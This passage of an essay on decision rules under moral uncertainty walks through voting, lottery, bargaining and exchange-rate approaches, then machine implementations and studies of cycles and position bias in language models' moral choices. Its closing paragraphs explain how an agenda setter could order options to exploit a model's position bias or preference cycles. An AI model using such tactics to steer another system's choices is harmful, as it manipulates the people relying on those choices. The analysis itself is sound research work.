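The proposal's dependence on the paper may also seem contrived, though less so when somebody else sets the agenda, since campaigners have good reason to bring their proposal forward just when the trustee has become readier to accept it. Gustafsson gives a second version without this link. In the trustee's case, a coin toss decides which of two proposals she receives, regardless of which theory the paper supported. One is worth 7 on T1 and 1 on T2, the other 1 on T1 and 7 on T2, and the current programme is worth 6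 on both. She accepts a proposal only when it is better than the current programme on the theory the paper supported. This gives 5 + 3e on each theory, or 5.3 when e is 0.1, whereas always refusing gives 6.

### Why the other rules fail too

Several rivals of My Favourite Theory give the trustee the same advice. In the first version of the case, accepting the proposal has a 60% chance of being right, so My Favourite Option recommends it. The Borda Rule gives accepting 20 points and refusing −20.

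Variance normalisation, which MacAskill and colleagues call variance voting, takes more account of how theories measure value. It rescales each theory so that the values of the options have the same variance, meaning the same average squared distance from their mean, and then averages the rescaled values, weighted by credence. But when there are only two options, equal variance makes the gap between them the same size on every theory. If the paper supports T1, the gap is 1 on T1 and 3 on T2 before rescaling and equal afterwards, so the rule picks the option favoured by the theory with 60% credence.

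Gustafsson thinks the problem is general. Without an exchange rate, we can say only that two theories disagree about the trustee's choice and that one is slightly more credible. It is hard to see why she should follow the less credible one.

She could escape by judging whole plans before she reads the paper.

| Plan | Expected value on T1 | Expected value on T2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept either proposal | 3.4 | 3.4 |
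| Accept only if the paper supports T1 | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| Accept only if the paper supports T2 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| Refuse either proposal | 4 | 4 |

The Borda Rule applied to these four plans selects refusing, because that plan comes second on both theories. But if the paper then supports T1, the trustee must turn down a proposal that her more credible theory favours because of a different proposal she would have received if the paper had supported T2.

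This violates *Decision-Tree Separability*, the principle that whether a choice is appropriate does not depend on options the agent can no longer reach. A rule that makes no comparisons between theories must therefore either sometimes require a plan that is worse in expectation on every theory or let unreachable options affect the choice. Gustafsson finds both unacceptable. He adds that sticking to the original plan, as a resolute agent would, means ignoring moral evidence that has arrived since.

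*Money Pump Arguments Assume Memoryless Agents* challenges the assumption of Decision-Tree Separability. Giving up this assumption is harder for the trustee than for Jason, because he would have to remember an applicant he had turned down, whereas she would have to be guided by a proposal that nobody made.

### Drawing lots

An agent could also choose among theories by lottery instead of by vote. In the simplest such rule, *Random Dictator*, the agent follows a theory drawn at random, with each theory's probability equal to the agent's credence in it. If Jason draws once with all three applicants on the list, he hires A with probability 30%, B with 30% and C with 40%. The order of the interviews makes no difference. Adding a slightly worse version of B doesn't help the recruiter, since no theory ranks it first. Removing A does help him, because virtue theory's 30% then goes to B, doubling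 B's chance to 60%.

The order matters again if Jason draws afresh at each pairwise comparison. Suppose his three theories are equally credible, and he compares A with B before C comes in. Two of the three theories favour A over B, two favour B over C, and two favour C over A, so:

- A wins the first comparison with probability 2/3. C then replaces A with probability 2/3, which gives 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9.
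- B wins the first comparison with probability 1/3. C then replaces B with probability 1/3, which gives 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9.

C's total chance is 5/9, and A and B have 2/9 each. With a single draw, each would have had 1/3. The applicant who comes last has this advantage because they have to survive only one draw. With Jason's actual credences, the chances are as follows.

| Procedure | A hired | B hired | C hired |
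|---|---|---|---|
| One draw over all three | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Pairwise draws, A last | 54% | 18% | 28% |
| Pairwise draws, B last | 21% | 51% | 28% |
| Pairwise draws, C last | 21% | 18% | 61% |

The recruiter can raise B's chance from 30% to 51% by introducing B last. He gains less than he did when Jason followed the majority of his credence, because he could then make B certain. If he can also reopen the question, he can keep asking Jason to draw between B and the current choice until B comes up, and then close the search.

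*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) gives an extreme case of the same weakness. An agent can take an option that is terrible according to theories holding 99.9% of its credence but strongly favoured by a theory holding 0.1%. The chance that it takes the option is one in a thousand on a single draw, but the chance that it does so at least once in a thousand draws is about 63%. A single draw over complete plans would limit this risk. According to the paper, though, it is doubtful that the agent could keep to one draw, since each revision of its credences would seem to call for another.

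### Bargaining before the draw

Random Dictator also never selects a compromise. Suppose one theory values three options at 0, 99 and 100, and an equally credible theory values them at 100, 99 and 0. The rule always picks the first or third option, although the middle one is almost ideal on both theories.

Newberry and Ord address this by letting the theories' delegates negotiate before they vote. Under their preferred method, *proportional chances voting*, each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Without an agreement, each delegate in the example has an even chance of getting 0 or 100, an average of 50, so both sides gain by agreeing to vote for the middle option. Even a large majority has reason to bargain with a small minority, because every vote affects the lottery.

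A lottery could still select an option with hardly any support. Newberry and Ord therefore suggest that the delegates bargain and vote in the belief that a lottery will decide, but that the option with the most votes then wins. Real legislators would soon notice this deception, but it can work here because the delegates are imaginary. Since the agent never draws lots, the order in which options are compared can again affect the result. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that the parliament's pairwise choices can form a cycle, and call this a major theoretical defect.

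Newberry and Ord also accept that a parliament that takes decisions separately can choose a sequence that is worse than another on every theory, because the delegates cannot concede a decision they care little about in return for a later one they care about more. Bundling decisions reduces the problem, and a single vote on everything the agent will ever do would remove it, but nobody could work out the result of that vote. They fall back on common sense to decide what should count as one decision. The recruiter could exploit this simply by presenting the vacancy as two small decisions instead of one.

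When the options are amounts of money, the agent can divide the money instead of the chances. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) give each theory control of a share of the agent's resources equal to the agent's credence in it. The theories' imaginary representatives then trade only when both sides gain. This would protect the donor whose three theories each favour a different cause. If the theories are equally credible, each controls a third of the money. The setter's opening proposal, which gives half to each of the first two causes and nothing to the third, fails because it spends money allocated to the third theory.

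Kaczmarek and colleagues show how trade between theories can improve on a simple division of resources. In their example, Jane gives equal credence to a theory on which more births are good and one on which they are bad. If she splits her savings between a fertility charity and a contraception charity, the effects cancel out and the result is worth 0 on both theories. If she gives everything to malaria prevention, the result is worth 3 on both. The bargaining rule picks the option with the largest product of gains, here 3 × 3 = 9. Multiplying one theory's values by ten would multiply every product by ten and would not change which option wins, so the rule needs no exchange rate between the theories' values.

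Jason has only one job to offer and can't divide it. To apply a bargaining rule of this kind, he would first have to decide who gets the job if bargaining fails, and whoever chose that default would influence the bargain.

### Putting every theory on one scale

If Jason's theories do measure value and he has exchange rates between their units, he can maximise expected choiceworthiness. The values in this table are invented but fit his theories' rankings.

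| Applicant | Virtue theory (30%) | Non-consequentialism (30%) | Consequentialism (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5.0 |
| B | 4 | 10 | 0 | 4.2 |
| C | 0 | 6 | 10 | 5.8 |

Each applicant now has one number, which stays the same whoever else applies and whenever the interviews take place. Jason ranks C first, A second and B third. He prefers C to B even though he has 60% credence in theories that favour B, because those two theories put B ahead by only 4, while consequentialism puts C ahead by 10. If A withdraws, he still hires C. The fee lowers an applicant's value on every theory, so he would never choose to pay it. The recruiter's only remaining move with the list is to keep both A and C off it.

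Fixed exchange rates also protect the trustee, whatever they are. Let one unit of T2 be worth k units of T1. When the paper supports T1, accepting gains 1 on T1 and loses 3 on T2, so she accepts only if

0.6 × 1 > 0.4 × 3k, or k < 0.5

When the paper supports T2, she accepts only if

0.6 × k > 0.4 × 3, or k > 2

No value of k meets both conditions, so she never adopts the plan of accepting either proposal.

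The rates have to stay fixed from one decision to the next. Ted Lockhart proposed rescaling the theories in each decision so that the best available option scores the same on all of them, and so does the worst. With two options, each theory then gives 1 to the option it prefers and 0 to the other, so an option's average score is the total credence in the theories that prefer it. Jason's choices would cycle as they originally did. The same happens if he applies variance normalisation to one pair at a time.

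### Where exchange rates come from

The usual objection is that any exchange rate is arbitrary, because moral theories don't specify how their units compare with other theories' units. MacAskill and colleagues show how much the rate can matter by comparing two forms of utilitarianism, one concerned with total wellbeing and the other with average wellbeing. Suppose an agent sets the rate so that the stakes are the same under both theories in a world with one person. In a world of eight billion, an extra unit of wellbeing for one person still adds 1 to the total, but only one eight-billionth to the average, so the total view determines almost every choice. If the agent instead equalizes the stakes in a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people, the average view determines almost every choice in the world of eight billion.

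Some pairs of theories are easier to compare than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an agent who is sure that welfare has value and unsure only whether beauty does too. That agent would naturally count a unit of welfare equally on both theories. This comparison doesn't extend to theories with no values in common, such as utilitarianism and Kant's ethics.

MacAskill and colleagues suggest that all theories may measure choiceworthiness on one universal scale. Gustafsson replies that, on such a scale, two versions of utilitarianism could agree about every choice but differ in how much everything mattered. The arguments for utilitarianism support both versions equally, so dividing credence between them would be as arbitrary as picking an exchange rate between theories.

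Makins, in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, instead bases the rates on how much the agent desires an option on the supposition that a given theory is true. A persuasive adviser may then be able to change the rates by changing the agent's desires.

Gustafsson defends arbitrary rates. An agent who applies the same rates throughout never has to follow a plan that is worse in expectation on every theory, and never has to consider options it can no longer reach. He concludes that maximising expected choiceworthiness might still be the best approach, even if its recommendations are partly arbitrary. The argument is a convincing defence of using some fixed rate, but it gives no reason to prefer one rate to another.

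A recruiter who advises Jason on exchange rates between the theories can therefore get any of the three candidates hired. If Jason counts each unit of virtue theory double, A's average rises to 8 and he hires A. If he instead counts each unit of non-consequentialism triple, B averages 10.2 and C 9.4, and he hires B. The recruiter has even more influence if a theory is merely ordinal, because someone then also has to invent the gaps between its options.

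The recruiter could also introduce a new theory with enormous stakes. If Jason gave 1% credence to a view on which hiring B was worth 1,000 and hiring anyone else was worth nothing, that view would add 10 to B's average. Newberry and Ord call this problem *fanaticism*. Under My Favourite Theory, the view would have no effect, and in a single draw it would have a 1% chance of being picked.

Exchange rates give a manipulator less precise control than an agenda does, though. A recruiter who controls the order of interviews can choose a different order for every vacancy. But if he persuades Jason to triple the weight of non-consequentialism, the new rate also applies to later vacancies, including those where the recruiter would rather keep out the best-qualified applicant.

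## Machines built to weigh several moral theories

Anyone who builds a machine to choose under moral uncertainty has to settle questions that Jason can leave vague, such as what counts as an option and how often the theories vote. Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman did this in 2020, in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Ecoffet and Lehman replaced the usual single reward with a separate score from each moral theory, and tested two ways of combining the scores:

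- *Nash voting*: A separate neural network casts votes for each theory. Every network has the same budget of votes for a whole run of the task, and learns to spend it to its own theory's advantage. The agent takes the action with the highest credence-weighted vote.
- *Variance voting*: The votes have to reflect each theory's actual values. This is the variance normalisation of MacAskill and colleagues, except that the program averages each theory's variance over the situations it meets.

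Nash voting gives every theory the same budget because allocating budgets in proportion to credence could reward splitting a theory in two. Suppose casting v votes uses v² of a budget. A budget of 0.6 then allows 0.77 votes and a budget of 0.4 allows 0.63, but splitting the second theory into two with budgets of 0.2 each allows them 0.89 votes in total, more than the first theory has.

Both methods need theories that measure value. For merely ordinal theories, Ecoffet and Lehman suggest using Borda scores as the values.

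### Voting on a runaway trolley

The tasks were simple simulations in which a trolley was about to hit between one and ten people. In the basic version, the agent could divert the trolley onto a single bystander. Under utilitarianism, everyone harmed counted, while under deontology, only harm that the agent caused counted.

Under Nash voting, the theory with more credence always won, however many people were on the track. That number mattered only when the agent faced two such choices in a row, because the networks then saved some of their votes for the second choice. In another task, the agent could divert the trolley onto two people as a compromise between doing nothing and pushing a large man in front of it. Nash voting almost never chose the compromise, but variance voting did when the credences were similar. Ecoffet and Lehman trained each version only once, and Nash voting often failed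 to settle on a stable policy.

They expected every method to have some such flaw because of Arrow's theorem. It implies that a voting rule that doesn't use chance can respect unanimous rankings and ignore irrelevant options only if one voter dictates the result. Variance voting respects unanimous rankings, so they tested whether an irrelevant option could sway it. They let the agent trigger a "doomsday" event that both theories ranked last:

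| Outcome | Value on utilitarianism | Value on deontology |
|---|---|---|
| Trolley hits one bystander | −1 | −1 |
| Trolley hits X people | −X | 0 |
| Doomsday | −300 | −10 |

The agent never chose doomsday, but in many cases adding that option made it do nothing instead of diverting the trolley. Doomsday spreads out the utilitarian values far more than the deontological ones, so rescaling shrinks the utilitarian gap between the other two outcomes.

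For a rough illustration, we can treat the task as a single choice between these outcomes and rescale each theory by its average variance as X runs from 1 to 10. With five people on the track, the trolley is diverted only if utilitarianism has at least about 57% of the credence. The threshold rises to about 89% when doomsday is added as an option. The program could delete options that every theory ranks last, but it would have to keep doomsday if a third theory with a tiny credence favoured it. Nash voting was unaffected in this test.

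### When one decision leads to another

In another task, the agent had to lie to a guard before it could push the large man. Lying and then not pushing him is worse than doing nothing according to deontology, and no better according to utilitarianism. Yet agents trained with Q-learning, a standard method, often lied and then did not push him.

The program forecast the results of each action incorrectly. It calculated the utilitarian value of lying as if utilitarianism would also control the next step, so the utilitarian vote for lying was too strong. The agent lied, and deontology then won the vote on pushing the man. A naive planner makes the same mistake. Ecoffet and Lehman corrected it by basing every theory's forecast on what the whole agent would do next, and the bad outcome then occurred only through rare training errors.

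If the scales stay fixed, variance voting amounts to maximising a single weighted sum, so its verdicts cannot form a cycle. But the scales depend on the situations the agent meets, and those depend on what it does. Ecoffet and Lehman describe a case with two equally credible theories in which each of two policies produces scales that favour the other, so training never converges. Someone who chose the training situations could presumably influence the scales too.

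The order of decisions affects Nash voting differently, because a network that uses up its votes early has none left for later. Ecoffet and Lehman worry that one theory might gain by creating situations that make another use up its votes, though they don't test this. An agenda setter could try the same tactic against deontology by scheduling a decision with high stakes under that theory just before the one the setter wants to win.

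### Borda voting in software

Kyle Bogosian proposed a machine design in 2017 that uses the Borda Rule, and Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki put it into practice in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023). The design averages the theories that share a scale and uses Borda scores for those that only rank options. It then combines the results by variance voting, which divides each set of scores by its standard deviation.

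Takeshita and colleagues trained language models on examples of utilitarian, duty-based and virtue-based judgements and gave the three theories equal weight. On a test of everyday moral judgements, the combined system was right 82.3% of the time, while the separate models scored between 71.5% and 77.1%. Three doctoral students in philosophy checked its verdicts on 16 pairs of acts and found 14 consistent with their own judgements.

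Bogosian wanted to calculate the standard deviations from a fixed, representative set of actions. Takeshita and colleagues found such a set hard to choose, so they used whichever options were being compared. When there are only two options, their system just counts how many theories favor each, so its pairwise verdicts can form a cycle like Jason's. Tests on separate pairs could not reveal such a cycle. A fixed set would keep the scales steady for theories that measure value, but the Borda scores would still depend on which options were listed.

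*Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* (2023) tested Borda voting on a larger scale, but also with only two options at a time. It used 51,122 people's answers to the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Six moral principles received seats in a 100-member parliament in proportion to how well they fitted those answers. With two options, Borda voting differed from majority voting only because members whose principle favoured neither option could give both a zero. The paper concludes that the outcome depends heavily on how the principles are formulated, which gives influence to whoever formulates them.

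### Protection against extreme theories

*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) describes a firefighting robot with 99% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in deontology. It can search a room where it expects to save two people, or save one person it can see in another room. These options score −1 and −2 under utilitarianism, and −10,000 and −1,000 under deontology. The credence-weighted averages are −100.99 and −11.98, so the robot saves the one person it can see, as deontology recommends, even though it has only 1% credence in that theory.

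They prove that a group of theories can dominate expected choiceworthiness in this way however small its total credence. They propose two alternatives. One is a trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme values at each end, up to a chosen share of the credence, before averaging. The other picks the option with the highest median value, again weighted by credence, and they prove that no group of theories with less than half the credence can systematically dominate it.

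Both rules score each option separately, so neither the order of comparison nor an extra option can change which of two options scores higher. With the invented values used earlier for Jason's theories, the medians are 5 for A, 4 for B and 6 for C. He hires C, even if he gives 1% credence to an additional theory on which hiring B is worth 1,000.

The rules still need a common scale, and changing an exchange rate can have odd effects on the median. If Jason counts each unit of virtue theory double, B's median rises to 8 while the others stay the same. He then hires B, even though virtue theory ranks A first. Also, once one theory has more than half the credence, the others have no effect on the median, as Szabo and colleagues acknowledge.

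### Credences that depend on the action

In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2025) let the situation change an agent's credences separately for each action. They want a robot with little time or computing power to give less weight to judgements that rely on forecasts of distant consequences, because it may make those forecasts badly.

In their example, a robot in a burning hospital can save a store of scarce insulin in the left room or an unconscious patient in the right room. It starts with 60% credence in act utilitarianism, which calculates the consequences of each act, and 40% in two-level utilitarianism, which follows rules where it has them and calculates otherwise. The robot cuts a theory's weight to a tenth wherever the theory's verdict relies on calculation. Only the two-level theory's verdict on the patient keeps its full weight, because it follows from a rule about saving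 lives. The robot then rescales the weights for each room so that they add up to 1.

| Theory | Value of left room | Credence for left room | Value of right room | Credence for right room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 1 | 60% | 0 | 13% |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 4 | 40% | 3 | 87% |
| Average | 2.2 | – | 2.61 | – |

The robot goes right, although both theories rank the left room higher. Szabo and Modgil prove that expected choiceworthiness can override a unanimous ranking like this under both of their methods for adjusting credences. The money pump left Jason with a dominated option after three offers, but here a single comparison is enough if someone describes the context in the right way.

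They don't regard this as a defect and compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses in the total. In their example, men were more likely than women to get into the University of California, Berkeley, although each department admitted women at a higher rate. But in that case the total was misleading and the departmental figures were the better guide, so the comparison seems to support the unanimous ranking.

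The reversal also depends on where each theory's zero is set. Subtracting 3 from both of the two-level theory's values leaves their ranking and the gap between them unchanged, but the averages become 1 for the left room and 0 for the right, so the robot goes left. Such a shift doesn't affect the choice under ordinary averaging. If the forecast about the insulin is unreliable, it would be safer to correct the insulin's estimated value within each theory.

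The list of options can also affect the choice. Suppose a self-driving car can save three pedestrians only by a swerve that will probably kill its passenger. Szabo and Modgil argue that if a less dangerous manoeuvre becomes available, the swerve may go beyond what morality requires, and the car should then give less credence to the theory that demands it. An agenda setter could therefore make the swerve less likely by adding an option, even one the car would never choose.

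### Cycles and position bias in language models

No study appears to have tested an agenda setter against a system that aggregates moral theories. The closest evidence comes from moral choices by language models, where a true cycle in preferences is easy to confuse with a bias toward options in a certain position. Suppose a model always picks the option listed first, whatever it is. If a setter lists A before B, B before C, and C before A, the model's choices form a cycle. Swapping the order within each pair would reverse this cycle but leave a true one unchanged.

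*CCD-Bench* (2025) measured position bias alone. It gave 17 models 2,182 dilemmas, each with ten answers reflecting the values of different cultures. The overall effect was slight, with a Cramér's V (a measure of association from 0 to 1) between 0.051 and 0.088. But the answer associated with Confucian Asia was listed first in 15.6% of the cases where models chose it, compared with 10% expected by chance. Putting that answer first therefore made models about 56% more likely to choose it than they were on average.

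*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) looked for cycles in the moral judgments of five models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick. The models had to say which of two acts was morally worse, such as cheating in a race or throwing a cat across a room. The acts violated seven moral principles, which make 21 pairs. Each model judged every pair at six levels of severity and in both orders, giving 60 complete sets of verdicts across the five models.

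In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's more probable answers fitted a single ranking. Barring exact ties, the other 24 contained at least one cycle. Random verdicts would fit a ranking only 0.24% of the time, so the models' answers were far from random. GPT-5.2's answers fitted a ranking in 10 of its 12 sets. But reversing the order of presentation changed the ranking or the violations of it in 26 of 30 cases. Each set showed every pair in only one order, so position bias could have produced some of the cycles. The models also answered without reasoning first, and the results may not carry over to models that do.

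Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, come closer to isolating true cycles. They asked seven open-weight models which of two people a self-driving car should sacrifice, covering every pair among 50 types of pedestrian from the Moral Machine. They used four wordings and showed each pair equally often in both orders. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

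All seven models were more inconsistent than random variation around a single ranking would explain, even when the wording and order were fixed. The measure counts milder inconsistencies as well as true cycles, so it doesn't show how common true cycles are. For example, it counts a model that picks A over B and B over C 80% of the time each, but A over C only 60% of the time.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that each model contains several consistent rankings and draws on one of them for each answer. Such a model would resemble Jason, with hidden rankings in place of his theories. The researchers estimate that the number of rankings on the moral task ranges from one for Gemma 4 31B to nearly five for DeepSeek-R1 14B. But Gemma 4 31B's answers were also too inconsistent to come from a single ranking, so the explanation doesn't cover every case. Similar inconsistencies appeared when models compared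 city populations, which suggests that confusion, as well as divided values, can produce them.

Wasson and colleagues tested this kind of explanation. If every answer comes from some consistent ranking, the probabilities behind the three verdicts in a cycle can average at most two-thirds, the same limit that applies to credences. Only 13 of the 60 sets passed a full version of the test. When the researchers averaged each model's answers across severity and order, four of the five models passed. A good fit to pooled answers is therefore weak evidence that a model contains several rankings.

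An agenda setter can exploit position bias without knowing any of a model's verdicts. Exploiting a true cycle requires knowing them, but anyone with access to the same model can ask it about each pair in advance. The setter must then keep the wording and order the same, since the verdicts might otherwise change.
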